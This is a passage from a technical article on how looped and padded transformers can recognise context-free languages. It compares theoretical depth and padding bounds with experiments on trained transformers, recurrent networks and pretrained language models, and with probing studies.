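At the symbol for a possible edge, the transformer looks up the marked items that would justify the edge. For an edge from (i, A, j] to (i, B, k], these are the items (k, C, j] for which the grammar has a rule A → BC. Each edge has only a constant number of these items, so they don't need padding symbols of their own.

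With the four-nonterminal grammar for aⁿbⁿ and a string of 20 symbols, this comes to 1,600 items, 256,000 possible edges and 256,000 extra nodes, or about half a million padding symbols. The general construction needed about 12.8 billion for the same grammar and string length.

### Linear grammars need only one pass

In a linear grammar, every rule can be written as A → aB, A → Ba or A → a. (The grammar for aⁿbⁿ above is a linear grammar in Chomsky normal form.) Each step down the parse tree removes one symbol from one end of the string. The item that justifies an edge is always the one for this symbol, which the algorithm marks before the first pass. All the needed edges therefore exist from the start, and one pass finds every true item.

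This reduces the number of repetitions to O(log N). It also reduces the padding to O(N²), because only the first or last symbol can be split off, so each item has a constant number of edges.

The theorem requires one grammar that is both linear and unambiguous. Jerad and colleagues point out that a language can have one grammar that is unambiguous but not linear and another that is linear but ambiguous, which isn't enough.

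For some languages in this class, the bounds are far from the best possible. Palindromes need only N padding symbols and a fixed number of layers, and aⁿbⁿ needs no padding. Every regular language also has an unambiguous linear grammar, which generates the string symbol by symbol while its nonterminals track the state of an automaton, and the construction in the section on looping recognises regular languages without padding. But the class as a whole probably needs logarithmic looping, because it includes W(S₅).

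### Depth against padding

The table compares the results of Jerad and colleagues, leaving out constant factors. The last column gives the maximum string length if the padding must fit into 128,000 symbols and the model has both causal and unmasked heads.

| Languages | Repetitions | Padding, both kinds of head | Padding, causal heads only | Longest string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True Boolean formulas in postfix | log N | none | none | no limit from padding |
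| Unambiguous linear | log N | N² | N³ | 357 |
| Unambiguous | (log N)² | N³ | N⁴ | 50 |
| All context-free | log N | N⁶ | N⁷ | 7 |

The extra factor of N for causal heads comes from the same conversion as in the general case.

Both constructions in the last two rows work for an unambiguous grammar. Ignoring constant factors, the general one uses about 10 repetitions and 10¹⁸ padding symbols for a string of 1,000 symbols, while the one for unambiguous grammars uses about 100 repetitions and 10⁹ padding symbols.

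The CKY algorithm also needs about N³ padding symbols. It works for ambiguous grammars too, but takes up to 999 repetitions for a string of this length. Unambiguity therefore reduces the depth compared with CKY, but doesn't reduce the padding. For short strings it doesn't reduce the depth either, since (log₂ N)² is about 19 when N is 20, and CKY also needs 19 repetitions.

### Why ambiguity costs space

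Jerad and colleagues say that general grammars need more padding to store all the ways to decompose an item. A more specific reason is that the dependency graph of an ambiguous grammar can contain exponentially many paths. For example, the grammar S → aS | Sa | a is linear but ambiguous. On a string of N a's, a path can remove a symbol from the left or the right at every step, so there are 2ᴺ⁻¹ paths from the item for the whole string to the items for single symbols.

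The pebble game still gives the right answer here, but it is slow, taking about N rounds. An item of length m depends on two items of length m − 1, and the game computes both of their values in the same round. Until then the longer item has no known S operand, so the game can't shorten that item's path in advance and evaluates only one length per round.

The model can get back to log N repetitions by using the graph connectivity method from the section on looping. That method keeps a record for every pair of vertices and uses v³ padding symbols for v vertices. The dependency graph has about N² vertices, so the padding is again N⁶.

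The exponent is the same as in the general construction because both use the same records. A path from one item to another is a slashed item, and joining two paths at a midpoint is a GAP cut. When the grammar is unambiguous, one pointer per node can replace the table of all pairs.

Recognition is probably harder for linear grammars in general than for unambiguous linear grammars. Sudborough's NL-complete language has a linear grammar, so recognising linear languages in general is as hard as graph connectivity. The padding bounds only describe the best constructions that Jerad and colleagues found, so they don't prove that ambiguous grammars need more padding.

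Rytter's 1987 algorithm recognises unambiguous languages in logarithmic time but uses about N⁷ processors, more than the N⁶ of Brent and Goldschlager for all context-free languages. It uses the uniqueness of paths to ensure that two processors never write to the same memory cell at once. Attention heads have no such conflicts, so Jerad and colleagues can use unambiguity to reduce padding instead.

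A theorist has to know that a grammar is unambiguous before applying the construction that needs fewer resources, and no algorithm can decide this for every grammar. This isn't a problem for many programming languages, because their parsers rely on deterministic grammars, which are always unambiguous.

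## Whether trained transformers match the theory

The constructions for context-free languages use parameters chosen by hand. Jerad and colleagues also trained transformers on six context-free tasks to test whether looping and padding help when the parameters are learned. Looping and padding helped on some tasks, but none of the models reliably recognised any of the six languages on long strings.

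### Looping and padding on six tasks

Each model had a budget of 1.2 million parameters, a causal mask, no position encodings and three blocks of two layers. The fixed-depth models ran the middle block once, for a total of six layers. The looped models ran it log N times for a string of N symbols, for a total of about 22 layers when N is 500. Training used a million strings of up to 50 symbols and the test used 2,000 strings of up to 500, so the scores depend on how well a model handles inputs longer than those it was trained on. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best of five training runs.

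| Task | Fixed depth | Looping | Looping and linear padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 90 | 94 | 93 |
| Dyck(1) | 85 | 86 | 86 |
| Dyck(2) | 83 | 84 | 87 |
| Palindromes | 68 | 67 | 72 |
| Boolean formulas, infix | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| Boolean formulas, postfix | 67 | 75 | 75 |

The results for postfix formulas agree best with the theory. Looping raises accuracy by eight points, the largest gain in the table, and padding adds nothing. This fits the theorem that log N repetitions are enough for these formulas without padding. The palindrome result is also plausible, since accuracy rises only when the model has padding, and the causally masked recogniser described earlier compares mirrored symbols at padding positions after the string. The comparison doesn't include a fixed-depth model with padding, so it is unclear whether looping contributes to that gain.

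The results for infix formulas, which put each operator between its operands, are harder to explain. The method for postfix formulas also works with brackets, but looping alone lowers accuracy by two points, and looping with padding raises it only one point above the fixed-depth model.

With 2,000 test strings, sampling error alone typically moves a score by about one point, so the one-point differences mean little. Choosing the best of five runs adds uncertainty, because a type of model whose results vary widely is more likely to have one lucky run.

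Only some of the rows test the new theorems. The padding was proportional to N, far less than the constructions for general and unambiguous grammars require, and the models used standard pre-norm instead of multi-pre-norm. A low score therefore doesn't contradict the theorems. A gain from looping also doesn't show that a model has learned the pebble game, since looping adds computation of every kind.

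The fixed-depth scores show a gap between what transformers can express and what they learn. In theory, two layers are enough for aⁿbⁿ and five for Dyck(2), but trained six-layer models scored only 90 on aⁿbⁿ and 83 on Dyck(2).

### What simple shortcuts would score

Some of these accuracies are less impressive than they look. Except for the formulas, the negative examples (strings outside the language) come from a method described in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2025). Some are random strings, and others are members of the language with a few random edits. In that paper's datasets, half of all strings belong to the language, and each kind of negative example makes up about a quarter. If the test sets of Jerad and colleagues have the same proportions, we can estimate a crude rule's accuracy.

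A model that checks only that no a comes after a b would accept every member of aⁿbⁿ and reject nearly every random string. If each edited string has one edit, the model would reject about half of them, because a replacement almost always breaks the order, an insertion does so about half the time and a deletion never does. It would then misclassify about an eighth of the test strings and score about 88% without comparing the numbers of a's and b's. Its score would be higher if the edited strings had several edits.

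The palindrome test language contains only strings of even length. A rule that accepts every even-length string rejects about half of the random strings and two thirds of those with a single edit, so it scores almost 80. All three palindrome scores in the table are lower, so they give little evidence that any of the models compares mirrored symbols. However, checking whether a length is even is itself hard for transformers of this kind.

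Butoi and colleagues also found that their transformer had the most trouble with strings only one or two edits away from the target language. This held for brackets of two types nested at most three deep and for strings that repeat 01.

### Depth and width for tracking permutations

The experiment in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* matches the theory more closely. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to read a sequence of even permutations of five objects and give the product so far at every position. This task is as hard as W(S₅) for parallel computation, so transformers of fixed depth should fail on long inputs unless TC⁰ equals NC¹.

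One series of models had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. For each setting, the researchers took the best run and recorded n, the last position at which the model was right at least 95 per cent of the time. They then fitted a line to each series, with d for depth and w for width:

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 (r² = 0.93)

n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7 (r² = 0.98)

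Here r² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. The lines give these lengths:

| Layers, at width 512 | Length | Width, with 6 layers | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | 128 | 9 |
| 12 | 55 | 256 | 16 |
| 18 | 132 | 512 | 23 |
| 24 | 313 | 1,024 | 30 |

Adding about five layers doubles the length that a model can handle, whereas doubling the width adds only about seven symbols. If the width trend held, a six-layer model would need a width of about 2⁴⁹ to reach the 313 symbols that 24 layers can handle.

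Merrill and Sabharwal compare the slope of 4.8 layers per doubling with their own constructions, which need four if the layers may differ and eight if they repeat. The slopes are similar, but the trained models need far fewer layers in total. With 24 layers, the construction with differing layers handles inputs of only 16 symbols, including the end marker. If both trends continued, it would need fewer layers than the trained models only once n exceeded about 67 million. The trained models have probably learned a method that needs fewer layers than this construction, at least at these lengths and with an error rate of up to 5 per cent.

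The result for width is weaker evidence than its r² suggests, because the series has only four widths. The theory requires width to grow faster than any polynomial in n, and the fitted line implies exponential growth. But the cubic w = 106 + 0.033n³ is within 7 per cent of that line at all four points, so data over such a short range can't distinguish exponential from polynomial growth.

The researchers also trained eight models with 24 layers but only three with 9, which favours the deepest setting when only the best run counts. The models couldn't learn long sequences directly, so training had to start with sequences of length 2 and repeatedly double the length. The experiment supports the claim that depth should grow with log n, but it doesn't test looping because none of the models repeated a block.

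### Seven theories on the same tasks

Altabaa and colleagues tested how well theories of transformers in general forecast what training achieves. Four of their seven theories are familiar: a task is easy if it is star-free, in AC⁰, in TC⁰ or expressible in C-RASP. The other three are new here:

- Massively parallel computation (MPC) treats the positions as machines that exchange limited messages. A task is easy if a constant number of rounds is enough, however much each machine computes between rounds.
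- The bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) cuts the input in two. A task is easy if a constant number of bits and symbols from the first part is always enough to finish the job in the second.
- Sensitivity, a theory of learnability, counts how many input bits would change the answer if flipped. A task is hard if the average count grows in proportion to the input length.

The researchers worked out what each theory implies for 19 tasks and ran three experiments. In the first, they trained and tested four-layer transformers on inputs of the same size n, up to 256. In the second, they trained models on sizes up to 32 and tested whether the models generalised to 256, using 27 combinations of model size and position encoding. In the third, they gave the tasks to five pretrained language models, the newest from March 2026, with reasoning switched off. They counted a task as easy if some model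 scored at least 90 per cent at the largest size, on a scale where the best constant answer scores 0 for most tasks.

The table shows how many forecasts were right. The last row is a rule that calls every task hard.

| Theory | Same size (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Language models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
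| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the theories' predictions that a task is hard are much more reliable than their predictions that a task is easy. In the first experiment, 34 of the seven theories' 40 predictions of "hard" were right, compared with 47 of their 83 predictions of "easy". Part of the difference arises because 11 of the 19 tasks were hard, but the predictions of "hard" were right much more often than that base rate alone would explain. For language models, no theory does as well as predicting that every task is hard.

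Each theory fails where it leaves out something that transformers can do or allows something that they can't learn. Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO assume hard attention and therefore predict that MAJORITY is hard, yet small transformers learned it and generalised to longer inputs. C-RASP has no content-based lookup, so it predicts that it is hard to find the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and return the symbol after it. Transformers learned this task at every size, and 5 of the 27 combinations generalised to 256. TC⁰ and MPC classify almost every task as easy, including PARITY and binary addition, which the models failed to learn. BAPO also classifies PARITY as easy, because a single bit can summarise the first part of the input. Sensitivity is right about PARITY but wrong about binary addition and about looking up two or three bits and combining them.

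A prediction can also be correct for the wrong reason. The failure on PARITY seems to come from optimisation rather than expressivity. The models failed even on eight-bit strings. There are only 256 of these, few enough to memorise, yet training accuracy stayed between 50 and 59 per cent even with 65,536 examples.

In another task, models had to decide whether a given edge appears in a list of edges. They failed when training gave feedback only on the final answer, but succeeded at nearly every size when the query came first and training also labelled each edge as matching or not. The lack of intermediate feedback is also a problem for looped models. "Hard" in this study therefore means hard to learn under one training recipe, which in the first experiment was 2,048 optimisation steps.

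The Dyck results bear most directly on context-free languages. The models had to list the permitted next symbols after every bracket, which is more demanding than accepting or rejecting a string. With nesting of at most four levels, small transformers succeeded at every size they trained on. With unlimited nesting, they succeeded only up to 64 pairs of brackets, although fixed-depth transformers can in theory handle any number. For Dyck(1), one run out of five in one of the 27 combinations generalised from 32 pairs to 256. That combination had a start marker and no position encodings, as in the theory of C-RASP. Other tasks needed other encodings, which none of the theories accounts for. Looking up a position worked with sines and cosines, and finding an earlier occurrence worked with relative encodings.

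The language models handled only two tasks reliably: detecting whether any symbol in a list differs from the rest, and finding an edge in a list. They failed on long inputs for MAJORITY, although the small models had learned it. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most tasks up to size 128. The theories concern a single pass through the model without intermediate steps, so this result doesn't contradict them.

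The study didn't cover looping or padding, but the theorem that transformers can recognise every context-free language is also a claim of ease.

### Comparison with recurrent networks

Recurrent networks read a string one symbol at a time and update a fixed-size memory after each. Butoi and colleagues compared two kinds, a simple recurrent network and an LSTM, with causally masked transformers on 18 formal languages. All the models had five layers and about 64,000 parameters. They trained on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and were tested on strings of up to 500. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the best of 40 models for each type of network.

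| Language | Transformer | Simple recurrent | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Repetitions of 01 | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| Two bracket types, at most three deep | 82 | 100 | 98 |
| MAJORITY | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Palindromes of even length | 63 | 81 | 88 |

The recurrent networks did better on most of the languages. A recurrent network can recognise PARITY by keeping one running bit, as a finite automaton does, whereas a transformer has no running memory within a single pass. The transformer did better on MAJORITY, where averaging over the whole string is enough.

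Expressivity doesn't explain the palindrome scores. With bounded precision, a recurrent network has finitely many states and can't recognise palindromes, whereas a transformer with position encodings can do so with two layers. Yet in a second set of experiments, which chose models by their performance on short strings only, the LSTM averaged 76 per cent, with very little variation between runs, and the transformer averaged 58 per cent. The LSTM may have relied partly on string length, since checking only whether the length is even would score close to 76 per cent, and a two-state automaton can do that.

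No type of network solved any non-regular language except MAJORITY. Larger models rarely helped, and extra training objectives, such as predicting the next symbol, did not help consistently.

### Signs of parsing inside trained models

Researchers use probes to study what a model represents, because accuracy doesn't show how the model reaches its answers. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the model's internal vectors. For a context-free grammar, that property could be which nonterminal derives a given substring.

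Jerad and colleagues cite three such studies as signs that transformers parse in parallel. By their account, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found that transformers simulate a dynamic program over items and use attention to combine the results from different positions. Schulz and colleagues (2025) found that transformers learn subgrammars, which generate parts of the strings, in parallel. Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that transformers encode the information needed for the inside–outside algorithm, which computes the probabilities of strings and their parts under a grammar with weighted rules.

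The first finding is the closest to the constructions, because their padding symbols store the same items. But CKY uses these items too, so recovering them with a probe doesn't show whether the model built them up from short stretches of the input to long ones or cut the parse tree in a balanced way.

The work of Schulz and colleagues, as described, concerns training. A model could learn several subgrammars at once and still process each string step by step through its layers, so this finding is only weak evidence about the algorithm the trained model uses.

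The inside–outside algorithm comes closer to slashed items. Its "outside" part gives a weight to everything around a stretch, which corresponds to the slashed item (0, S, N]/(i, A, j]. But these items all have the whole string as their outer stretch, so there are only about N² of them. The fast algorithm also needs items with shorter outer stretches, which brings the total to about N⁴.

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present in a form the probe can extract, and the model might not use it. A stronger test would change the stored value of an item and check whether the model's answer changes as the grammar implies. Researchers could also distinguish the two algorithms by recording the layer at which each item becomes available. With CKY, that layer should increase with the height of the item's parse tree, while with balanced cuts it should increase only with the logarithm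 of the item's length.

Jerad and colleagues write that their theorem unifies the probing results. The theorem shows that a transformer can combine items and slashed items in logarithmic depth. But a model without padding has no separate position for each slashed item, so it can't be running their construction as written, whatever a probe finds in its vectors.
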